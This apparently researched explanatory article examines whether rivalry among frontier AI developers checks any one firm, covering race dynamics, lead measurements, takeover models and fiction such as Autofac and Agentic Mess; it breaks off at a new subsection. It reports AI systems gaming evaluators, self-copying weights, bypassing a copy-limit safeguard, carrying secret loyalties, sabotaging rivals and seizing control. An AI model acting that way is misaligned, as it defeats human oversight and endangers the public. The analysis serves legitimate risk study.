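# Competition between AI-powered firms as a check on any single developer

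## What it means for rival firms to check an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best capability available at the time. Several now compete, and AI risk researchers disagree about whether that competition makes any one of them less dangerous. Rivals act as a check when something they do, or could do, lowers the harm one developer can cause. They can also push each other into a race, a contest in which finishing earlier gives a firm a larger share of a prize but moving faster reduces safety.

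### The rival firms in late 2026

The best-known rivals are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and Baidu in China. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 44 models from the four American firms in 2026 up to that point, 12 of them in the last six weeks. The top firm's lead over the next developer, in months or in capability, is small. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

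AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or money, now make up much of what these firms sell. In October, OpenAI released a model for operating computers at scale. An AI-powered firm is a company in which agents do a large share of the research, operations or decision-making, and a frontier developer can become one by putting its own agents to work. Writers on the subject call a world multipolar if several actors hold comparably advanced AI, and unipolar if one holder is dominant.

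### Two dangers from a single developer

A single developer can do harm by gaining power over everyone else, or by releasing or losing control of a system that works against people's intentions.

The owners of an AI system can gain power with it even when it works properly and does what they tell it to do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that a person can) improves so quickly that it determines what happens next for the world. Such a project could stop other developers by sabotage, persuasion or force. It could also hand power back, but only by its own choice. The scenario is speculative, and its likelihood depends on how fast, large and concentrated the progress is.

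People can lose control of an AI system without anyone having bad intent. One cause is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, a developer may reward a stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

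A lost coin harms nobody, but the same kind of fault could do harm in an agent with money and network access. A developer may also lose control of a system. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model that had the opportunity copied to new servers what it had been led to treat as its own weights. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them.

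Competition from a rival may check a developer's grab for power but do nothing about a misaligned system. Suppose firm A finishes a powerful system in March and firm B finishes an equally good one in April. If A's directors try to dictate terms to customers and governments, their leverage lasts only until April, when everyone can turn to B. Now suppose A's directors mean well, but their system is misaligned and copies itself onto rented servers in March. B had no right to inspect the system beforehand, and launching its own product in April does not remove the copies. The copies are a shared hazard, meaning that they could cause a disaster that harms every firm and the public, whichever firm is responsible. B's system might help to track them down, but only if defending against such a system is not much harder than attacking with it.

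### How rivals could restrain a developer

There are four main ways in which rivals could act as a check:

- They can deny the leader a decisive lead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on what a world of many advanced AIs would look like, gives the reasoning: a leader needs time to turn better AI into control over others, and a close competitor leaves it little. What matters is the length of the lead, which measures of market concentration, based on shares of sales, do not capture.
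- They can take customers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026 Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expects $53 billion for Anthropic, while OpenAI expects $35 billion for itself. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, with a warning that the two firms count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI has since offered discounts to undercut its rival.
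- They can expose faults. A competitor has the technical skill to find a flaw in another firm's system and a commercial reason to publicise it.
- They can threaten retaliation, so that a firm that attacks a rival or tries to shut it out expects to pay for it.

These checks address different dangers. A short lead limits what the leading developer can seize but does not improve its training. The threat of retaliation deters deliberate acts better than it prevents unforeseen accidents. Customers could in principle punish a careless developer, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says this requires customers to want safer systems and be able to tell which ones are safer. The shift in revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that buyers switch quickly for a better coding tool or a lower price, but it is not evidence that they switch for safety.

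Exposing faults can help guard against both dangers. Forethought gives the example of secret loyalties, where an AI system is built to covertly serve one person or faction. Insiders could install these more easily if there were only one project, because fewer independent experts would be able to notice. A rival can buy a released model and test it for as long as it likes, but it usually cannot test one that the developer is still using only in-house.

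This check depends on the rivals continuing to compete. Firms sometimes collude tacitly, keeping prices high or dividing a market without an explicit agreement, and they then have less reason to expose each other.

### How rivalry could add danger

The most familiar worry is that firms will rush. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can push firms to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that firms may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to build, such as limits on an agent's permissions. According to Forethought, rushing is worst in the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work and a pause would help most. A rule that limits the speed or risk of development for all firms at once would reduce the pressure, since no firm would fall behind its rivals by obeying it.

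Rivalry also gives firms a reason to steal from one another, and several projects give outside thieves more targets than one, each with its own security system that can fail. A single merged project would not necessarily be safer, because it might attract more serious attacks earlier, and a big enough one could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate firms combined. A developer can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Through either theft or distillation, a firm with no safeguards can acquire an ability that a cautious firm had kept behind safeguards.

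Sabotage means spending effort on making a rival worse rather than improving oneself. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* includes two versions, an open attack that deletes a competitor's weights and a quiet one that plants small, hard-to-find errors in its code. AI models already have some of the skills involved. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, and that OpenAI limits the model to approved security customers. The same skill can be used to repair software or to break into it. Good alignment on both sides would not rule out a fight, because agents that faithfully serve their owners can still come into conflict when the owners' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

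Finally, each additional project is another that can go wrong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a case in which several research groups could each publish an AI system useful both for biology and for making biological weapons. Any group that decides the benefits outweigh the risks can publish alone, even if the others disagree, so the least cautious group determines the outcome for everybody.

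### Two opposed intuitions

Many people start from the view that dispersed power is safer. Political history supports this view. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in its favour, connects rule from a single centre with totalitarianism and severe human rights abuses. A single organisation in charge of advanced AI could lock in its own values permanently, would be a single point of failure, and would attract ruthless people who want to run it. It would probably also test its systems less thoroughly than a whole field of competitors and outsiders would. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a post about the dangers of one dominant project, similarly concludes that multiple projects could ease much of the concern.

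Another argument is that when many systems are similarly strong, developers can still study what went wrong with the first seriously flawed one and build the next one differently. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares rogue AIs in such a world to criminals in a functioning society, who exist but do not take it over.

More competitors could instead mean more haste. A firm that would otherwise test for six more months may not do so if it expects a rival to launch in three. Every firm can reason this way and end up regretting the result. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat the AI race as a source of catastrophic risk separate from the technical problem of controlling AI. Competition might continue to do damage even after developers had learned to align their systems, because an AI that devotes part of its effort to helping people may lose ground to one that devotes all of it to its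 own expansion.

The two intuitions largely concern different dangers. Someone who mainly fears a takeover by the owners of AI will want several firms, while someone who mainly fears a misaligned system will worry more as the number of firms grows. The intuitions conflict directly over what happens after a system goes wrong, since the comparison with criminals holds only if defence is roughly as strong as attack. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberattacks. Forethought compared having one western AGI project with having several, and calls it very unclear which would be better overall. It tentatively guesses that merging the projects would do more harm than good, because a single project would hold so much power.

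### What the number of projects does to the risk

A short calculation shows the size of the worry about more projects. Suppose that each of N projects has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The figure is only for illustration. One project then has a 0.95 chance of getting through without a disaster. If the projects are independent, meaning that a failure at one firm makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster is what remains:

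1 − 0.95^N

This gives 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five.

The assumption that projects fail independently is probably a poor one. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of having many similar AI systems. Developers use similar methods, and some share a model outright. Shivam (2026) reports in *AI in 2026* that Apple announced in January that its future models would build on Google's Gemini. If five projects, each with a 5% chance of failure, had exactly the same flaw, they would all fail or none would, and the chance of at least one failure would drop back to 5%. However the failures are linked, that chance must lie between 5% and 25%.

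Shared flaws lower the total risk the formula gives, but that is not much comfort, because when one system fails there may be no sound rival left to help contain it. The formula leaves out containment and treats any single project's failure as a disaster. If sound systems can contain any rogue ones they outnumber, at least three of the five projects would have to fail to cause a disaster. With independent failures, the chance of that is about 0.1%, compared with 23% if one failure is enough.

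The 5% risk per project will also probably change as firms enter, and formal race models make it depend on how the firms choose between speed and safety. If haste raised the risk to 8% per project, the total for five projects would reach 34%. If scrutiny by rivals lowered the risk per project, the total would fall, but five independent projects would each have to reduce their risk to about 1% for the total to be no higher than that of one project at 5%.

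## Stories of machines fighting for rival companies

How rivals change the risk depends on how their systems interact. Fiction writers took up that question long before frontier developers existed. Their stories are not evidence about real AI, but they help identify which facts would matter. In most of them, the rivals are factories, governments or runaway programs rather than companies.

### Factories that fight over tungsten

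Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) takes place after a world war. A network of automatic factories makes food, clothing and tools and delivers them to the survivors. The institute that controlled the network is gone, and nobody knows how to give the factories new instructions. The survivors want to run industry themselves, especially because the network has used up half a dozen basic minerals.

They start by trying to get the network's attention. When three men smash a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. When they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they made up, the network sends a talking machine to investigate. The machine tells them that the factories will shut down once outside production duplicates their own. There is no outside production, and the network controls the equipment that people would need to start any.

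One of the men, O'Neill, then thinks of setting the factories against one another. They normally do not compete, because each has its own territory and crews from different factories ignore each other even at close range. The settlers go through their unfilled orders to see which materials each factory lacks, and find that Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten and search an overlapping area. They strip tungsten from cutting tools, electrical switches and surgical instruments and pile it at a spot equally far from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines arrive first and start carting it off, and Detroit's machines ram them. By the time the men get home, both factories are bringing up guns and gathering allies, and the settlers' own factory, in Kansas City, has suspended deliveries.

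Thirteen months later the settlers farm with handmade tools and travel by horse and cart. They watch a flying bomb from San Francisco follow an ore cart into the Kansas City factory and blow it up. They had hoped to take over the machinery, but the explosions have melted most of it together. Below the wreckage they find a sealed assembly line still running, firing capsules out of the mountainside. Each capsule holds microscopic machines that begin to build a miniature copy of the factory.

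The war therefore destroys much of the old network, as O'Neill planned. The people who started it lose their supplies and the tools they gave up as bait, gain almost no machinery, and will probably soon have factories around them again.

The plot needs factories of equal strength, with fixed instructions, that fight over a heap of metal rather than divide it. Dick lets them form alliances against an enemy, but neither side ever offers to split the tungsten. The factories also have no owners and do not depend on sales. Unlike them, a real company has a financial reason to avoid such a war, because it would run out of money if it stopped serving its customers for a year.

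### Copies that fight over servers

von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), in *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, moved a similar struggle onto the internet. They wrote the story at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting projects in AI safety. A small group of open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use, builds an agent that can rewrite its own program. They tell it to raise its average score on a set of tests. As a precaution, they add a routine that stops it from running more than one copy of itself.

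The agent treats the resulting error message as a bug and gets another AI model to help fix it. It then copies itself to outside servers. When people hunt down the copies, those that hide best survive and multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Eventually there are so many that they run into each other. Some cooperate, but most fight over computing power.

People suffer the side effects as online services fail, supply chains collapse and cities lose electricity. The strongest agent also loses some of its servers in the blackouts, so it offers to restore order in return for cooperation. Desperate people agree. The economy recovers, but competition among many similar systems has ended with one agent in control of most technical infrastructure.

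All the fighters descend from one agent, so this is not a war between firms, but rivalry between developers helps cause it. The open-source groups are trying to keep up with the large AI companies, which are rushing to build AGI and regain their advantage. The story assumes that an agent can greatly improve itself by rewriting the program around a language model, without retraining the model. Von Wendt and colleagues call their own assumptions about self-improvement unsupported speculation.

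### One AI held off by another

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) portrays rivalry more hopefully. Harold Finch, a programmer, has built the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts terrorist attacks for the US government. A competing system, Samaritan, later becomes active, and its operators kill people who threaten it. The Machine and a small group of human allies hold it off.

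Near the end, Finch has a virus that would destroy both systems, but he hesitates to use it. The Machine shows him simulations of a world in which he never built it, where Samaritan exists anyway and nothing opposes it. Finch releases the virus. Samaritan tries to escape by sending a copy of itself to a satellite, but a copy of the Machine follows and destroys it. One of Finch's closest friends dies making sure the Machine's upload succeeds.

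This is the most favourable case for rivals as a check. The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued for setting real AIs against one another. For the check to work, the series assumes a defending system that is about as capable as the attacker and so well aligned that it recommends a weapon that will destroy it. Human control is also weaker than it appears. The virus needs a password in Finch's voice, but the Machine has known the password all along and could have imitated him, so Finch makes the decision only because the Machine leaves it to him.

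### Rivals that join forces

In other stories, the systems stop opposing each other. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can tamper with it. Colossus detects a similar Soviet system, Guardian, and demands to be connected to it. The two computers develop a language their makers cannot follow. When the American and Soviet leaders cut the connection, each computer launches a missile, and the leaders restore the connection in time to save only one of the targets. The computers then merge and take control of the world.

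The film assumes that two systems built to deter each other would gain more by combining. It also depends on people having chosen, before the rivalry began, to give up the ability to switch Colossus off.

Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) reaches a similar result almost without violence. In 2052, a Machine manages the economy of each of the world's four regions. The Machines begin to make small errors that hurt people and companies linked to a movement against them. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the movement are disobeying the Machines' instructions and wants to suppress it. Susan Calvin, a robot expert, tells him that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity, and they now do slight harm to a few opponents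 to stay in charge.

Asimov assumes that engineers can build a working rule into the Machines, and that every region uses the same one. The four Machines therefore have no reason to fight. They also provide no check on one another, since all four agree that people should no longer decide. Calvin doubts that this is a loss, because economic forces and the environment had always limited people's choices.

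Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars*, which began with *Dissidence* in 2016, comes closest to a war between firms. Robots working for competing companies in a distant star system become conscious and side with each other against their owners. The owners' side revives long-dead political extremists as software and makes them fight the robots. MacLeod assumes that machines can acquire aims that no owner gave them. If so, a company could not count on a rival's robots to restrain its own, because the robots might have more in common with each other than with either employer.

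### Four variables behind the endings

The stories end differently largely because their writers gave different answers to four questions.

| Story | Who gives the agents their aims? | Can the rivals bargain? | Who bears the damage? | Can people stop the fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autofac* | An institute that no longer exists | They form alliances but do not share the tungsten | The settlers | No |
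| *Agentic Mess* | Developers, who set a test score as the goal | Some do | The public | No, the strongest agent ends it |
| *Person of Interest* | Finch, for the Machine | They reach no settlement | People on both sides | Yes, by destroying both systems |
| *Colossus* | Two governments | Yes, they merge | People near the missiles' targets | No |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | Engineers, through one shared law | They have no need to | A few opponents | There is no fight, but people have lost control |
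| *The Corporation Wars* | Companies at first, then the robots themselves | Robots from different companies do | Robots and revived humans | The owners try to, by force |

Dick's factories share a design, and so do Asimov's Machines, but only the factories fight. Each factory is trying to get the tungsten for itself, while the Machines all work for the good of humanity, so a gain in one region is welcome in the other three. Two AI agents loyal to rival firms would be in the factories' position, even if both ran on the same model. Real developers also cannot write a law into their models, which may be misaligned, as Asimov's engineers do.

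**Bargaining.** Rivals usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose the tungsten is worth 10 to each factory, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 4 by fighting. A factory that fights can expect to gain 5 − 4 = 1, while an even split would give it 5. Both should prefer the split if each trusts the other to keep to it. But in *Colossus*, the deal is worse for people than the standoff was. Bargaining makes a destructive war between AI systems less likely, but it also makes it easier for them to stop checking each other.

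Fighters have little reason to stop if the damage falls on others. In Dick's story, the settlers lose their food deliveries and the factories keep fighting. In the story by von Wendt and colleagues, the strongest agent restores the electricity once it starts losing servers to the blackouts. Damage to the fighters themselves can therefore end a war, although the winner may then set the terms of the peace.

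Starting a conflict between machines can be much easier than ending one. O'Neill needs only a heap of scrap metal to begin the war, and the same night he tells the others that it is too late to change their minds. The developers in *Agentic Mess* turn off their server, but by then copies are running elsewhere. Finch can end his war because he has prepared a weapon that works on both systems, including the one he would like to keep. A company that could shut down only its own agents could not end a war this way, and shutting them down during an attack might let its rival win.

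### What fiction can and cannot contribute

Governments have used stories to think about technology more systematically. *Stories From Tomorrow* (2023) is a collection from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for Britain's Ministry of Defence. It uses a method it calls "useful fiction", in which writers build an invented plot from research and interviews with experts. The first story, about quantum computing, is a Royal Marine's account of a defeat. Enemy machines have broken the encryption on her side's networks. A marine in a life raft can disable a robot submarine with a hand grenade because the submarine is looking for warships and ignores the raft.

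According to Dstl, readers absorb unfamiliar ideas more easily through characters, and a story gives a group a shared scenario to discuss. A story can also work as a kind of red teaming, in which planners look for weaknesses in a plan by taking an opponent's side or adding a complication. These benefits are plausible, and Dstl lists several armed forces that have commissioned such stories, but it reports no test of whether people plan better after reading them.

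O'Neill's plan in *Autofac* fails because he considers only whether two factories will fight, and not what they will stop doing once they are at war or what will be left of them afterwards. Anyone who hopes that AI-powered firms will restrain each other can ask the same questions. Hospitals, banks and other firms might lose services they had come to depend on if two AI-powered firms began to attack each other's systems.

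Stories can't be used to estimate how likely this is. Dstl says that its stories are not predictions and do not even show the most likely future. People have a reliable way to stop the fight in only one of the six stories in the table, but that proportion is no guide to the real odds, because writers need conflict and few would write a novel about rival firms competing on price without anything going wrong.

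Detail can also mislead, because it makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. *Agentic Mess* depends on open-source agents becoming a major movement, the leading developers not building AGI first, and self-improvement going far enough for an agent to copy itself. If each of these had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight, and the rest of the plot would lower the odds further.

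Readers raised some of these problems when von Wendt and colleagues published the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, replied that the best systems would probably stay with the big companies and that the open models of the time were too weak for the plot. Von Wendt agreed. He said the group had chosen the scenario because few people had described it in detail and to show that open-source AI could also be dangerous, not because it was the most likely. Another reader, Stuart Armstrong, asked them to label it as fiction from the beginning.

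To estimate how often AI agents would attack a rival, researchers would need records of both real intrusions by AI agents and cases in which an agent had the opportunity to attack but did not.

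## Whether rivals can stop one firm from pulling far ahead

A firm can resist an attack or refuse a competitor's terms only if its own systems are nearly as good. The balance-of-power argument, borrowed from international relations, starts from this premise. While several firms have similarly good systems, none can dominate, because the others can combine against it or offer its customers an alternative.

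The same reasoning applies to governments. In *Could a Company Overpower Nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers find them, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to depend on it too. A government can use one firm's system to guard against another's as long as the two are about equally capable. If one firm gets far enough ahead, the government will have no AI capable of guarding against that firm's system except the system itself.

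### How close the firms are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more models that took the lead by June 2026. None of them led for more than 98 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because they count models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so one company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts 12 changes between companies from GPT-4 to late 2026, so a company's lead lasted between three and four months on average.

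Other measures also show a close contest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On that kind of scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. In late November, Parekh's *AI* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads another index only at its most expensive setting, and the top models tie at the next setting down.

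Firms outside the leading group are further behind. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as caught up when the difference in scores is too small to be statistically significant. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all their best models.

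Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months and attributes the wider gap to tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and to American developers making distillation harder.

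### What market concentration shows

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the products and suppliers that AI depends on.

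| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| US threshold for "highly concentrated" | 1,800 | 5.6 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for AI models comes from one service that passes users' requests to many models, so it is only a rough guide to the whole market. The score is even lower, around 490, when it is based on the number of frontier models each developer releases.

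Rival developers compete with each other but rely on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing a supplier's product altogether, since even a large price rise would add little to the final cost. The balance between developers could change quickly if a chip supplier served one of them first or a government cut another off.

Market shares can also hide a large lead, since a developer with a fifth of the sales could have an unreleased model much better than anyone else's. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that the number of developers offering the best quality at some price point rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually keeps that position for only a few months. It also warns that self-improving AI, or selective access to the best models, could make a lead last.

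Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give two reasons to expect continued competition. They argue that the high cost of training a model and the low cost of running it need not produce a monopoly, because a model as good as today's best is cheap to train six months later. They add that having more users, and so more data, is less of an advantage now that developers improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which requires less user data.

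This is a good argument about prices but a weaker one about power, because a six-month delay that hardly matters to a customer could give the leader time to do something its rivals cannot undo.

### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and one firm is *L* months ahead, its capability is 2^(L/d) times its rival's. The table shows this ratio for the seven-week median lead, the four-month open-weight lag and the seven-month Chinese lag.

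| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |

The length of task that AI agents can do on their own doubles about every four months, according to Globaia, so the first column is closest to the present. The ratios compare capability, and an agent that can do tasks 16 times as long does not necessarily give its owner 16 times as much power.

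AI that speeds up AI research could let one firm pull far ahead even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose two firms both double their capability every four months, and the follower is four months behind. The leader then builds a system good enough at research to cut the doubling time to one month. Four months later the follower builds an equally good system, but by then the leader has doubled its capability four more times. The leader has gone from 2 times as capable as the follower to 16 times, although the follower is still four months behind.

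Planned Obsolescence argues that if a company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers at AI research, there is a good chance it would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2014. He imagined a system that takes nine months to go from human level to a "crossover point" and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover.

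### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

So far, the public record does not show a speed-up of that size. Epoch AI found that the top score on the capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. If AI were contributing more and more to its own development, the line should curve upwards.

The newest scores may curve slightly upward. The line starts at about 137 points, so it should have reached about 167 in late November 2026, but Globaia gives a top score of 174. The extra seven points equal six months of progress at the earlier rate. However, a few strong models are not enough to establish a new trend, and Epoch occasionally recalculates old scores, so numbers published at different dates may not match exactly.

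Accounts from inside the companies suggest a larger effect. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that using the Astra model before its release raised productivity so much that OpenAI moved some plans up by six months. It also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

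Sottiaux has an interest in praising his company's model, and he was talking about products, which a firm can ship sooner even if its AI isn't improving any faster. The 3.1 figure measures how much work the agents did, not how much of it was useful. But his account shows that a developer can benefit from a model its rivals cannot yet buy. Public rankings miss this kind of lead, so the real gap between firms may be larger than the figures above.

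### When a lead becomes control

Planned Obsolescence describes two ways a leading company could overpower a state. It could sell its AI to the police and the army but secretly train it to be loyal to the company. It could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the army. Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent both, but would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety work.

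The essay therefore suggests two laws. The first would make companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. The second would make them train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Both would need independent inspectors. The first law would have removed the head start that Sottiaux described, but it would also have put powerful hacking tools on open sale. A company could also cut off its customers' access during a dispute.

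Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, use a mathematical model to work out when the first power-seeking AGI could permanently disable the next one. The model has three quantities:

- attack time, *A*, which the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack
- defence time, *D*, which the follower needs to protect itself
- lag, *L*, the time by which the follower starts behind the leader.

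The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower needs to make up the lag and then build a defence. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days and a defence that takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. If the lag were seven weeks, the median lead between top models, any attack that took less than 49 days would succeed however quickly the follower could build a defence.

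The model measures the lead only in days. In the model, a system 16 times as capable as its rival has no advantage over one that is barely ahead, unless the extra capability makes the attack faster or the defence slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise this limitation and suggest making the chance of success depend on each side's strength.

An AGI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is then better on average if its chance of success is above 17%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, its chance of success must be above 75%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider making failed attacks worse for the attacker one of the more promising ways to prevent a single winner. They also favour faster automatic repair of software and keeping each system unsure whether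 it is ahead.

Additional rivals make total victory harder, because the leader has to defeat each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it faced three rivals and had an independent 80% chance of defeating each, it would have a 51% chance of defeating all three.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with several AGIs would probably be safer for people than a world with one. In their example, each AGI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single winner would have only that chance of being friendly, whereas about 10% of a large population would be friendly, and people could form alliances with other systems too. This assumes that the systems do not share a flaw, but Planned Obsolescence expects developers to train them in broadly similar ways.

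Several AGIs could also fight each other for a long time and harm people in the process. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend starting more projects for the sake of balance, because more projects would make it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems and harder to detect the ones that escape control.

### One Western project or several

Some people propose merging the Western AGI projects into one, probably with close government involvement. Forethought considered three issues in comparing this with keeping several projects.

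Merging Western companies' AI projects into one would end the race between those companies, although teams within the new project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies down without a merger. A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause for safety. But China could merge its own projects, and a single American project might be slower and less inventive. American leaders who had justified a merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause development.

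The merged project could concentrate power because it would have more resources than any single company, no Western rival to expose misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to others. The US president could also supervise one project more closely than five. Lawmakers could require the project to share access and accept outside checks. Forethought considers these rules weaker than competition, because the project could abandon a rule without losing business to a rival.

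A merged project would probably be harder to steal from, even if it attracted stronger attacks. Forethought thinks the added security would do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive for a serious attempt. The government could also give several companies strong protection, or require them to have it.

Forethought's tentative view that a merger would do more harm than good depends on how it weighs the risk of an AI takeover against the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Suppose that merging cut the chance of a takeover by a fifth, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10% would reject the merger if it raised the chance of a dictatorship by more than two percentage points. Someone who puts it at 50% would accept an increase of up to ten points. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment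 below 10% and says that many others put it higher. Those people could accept the rest of its analysis and still want a merger.

Forethought also expects China to speed up in response to a merger, but says it could be wrong if China lacks the chips. The reported limits on chip rental make a shortage more likely than it was in December 2024, when Forethought published its comparison. They do not make a strong case for merging, though, because a seven-month American lead already gives American companies some time to pause. Another American company a few weeks behind is more likely than China to prevent the leader from using that time.

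Developers might merge anyway if training became too expensive for more than one of them. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if the total revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each earning at an annual rate of at least $70 billion, according to Parekh. Their compute commitments, $750 billion and $895 billion, were more than ten times as large, so it is not yet clear that the market can pay for both.

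Forethought suggests keeping firms close by making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts both computing power and the efficiency of the training methods. Globaia reports that computing power grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold difference takes about 17 months to build up, or less once better methods are included. The rule would therefore probably not affect a lead of seven weeks, but it would limit a much larger one if regulators could enforce it against a company already that far ahead.

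Forethought thinks the design of the projects matters more than their number. A merged project could be limited to basic training and safety tests, and required to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would still depend on the project for their next model. Alternatively, separate companies could train their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. A company that wanted to dominate would then still face rivals able to resist it.

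## How more competitors change the choice between speed and safety

Close competition makes it hard for one firm to dominate the others, but it also affects how carefully firms work. A developer that is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival loses the lead if it spends an extra eight weeks on safety tests. In three mathematical models of how firms would act in this position, dating from 2013 to 2026, adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster.

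The solution to each model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. The firms take risks rationally, because caution would give a rival a better chance of winning. The models do not test how real companies behave, but they help identify the conditions that make rivalry dangerous.

### Spending a lead on safety

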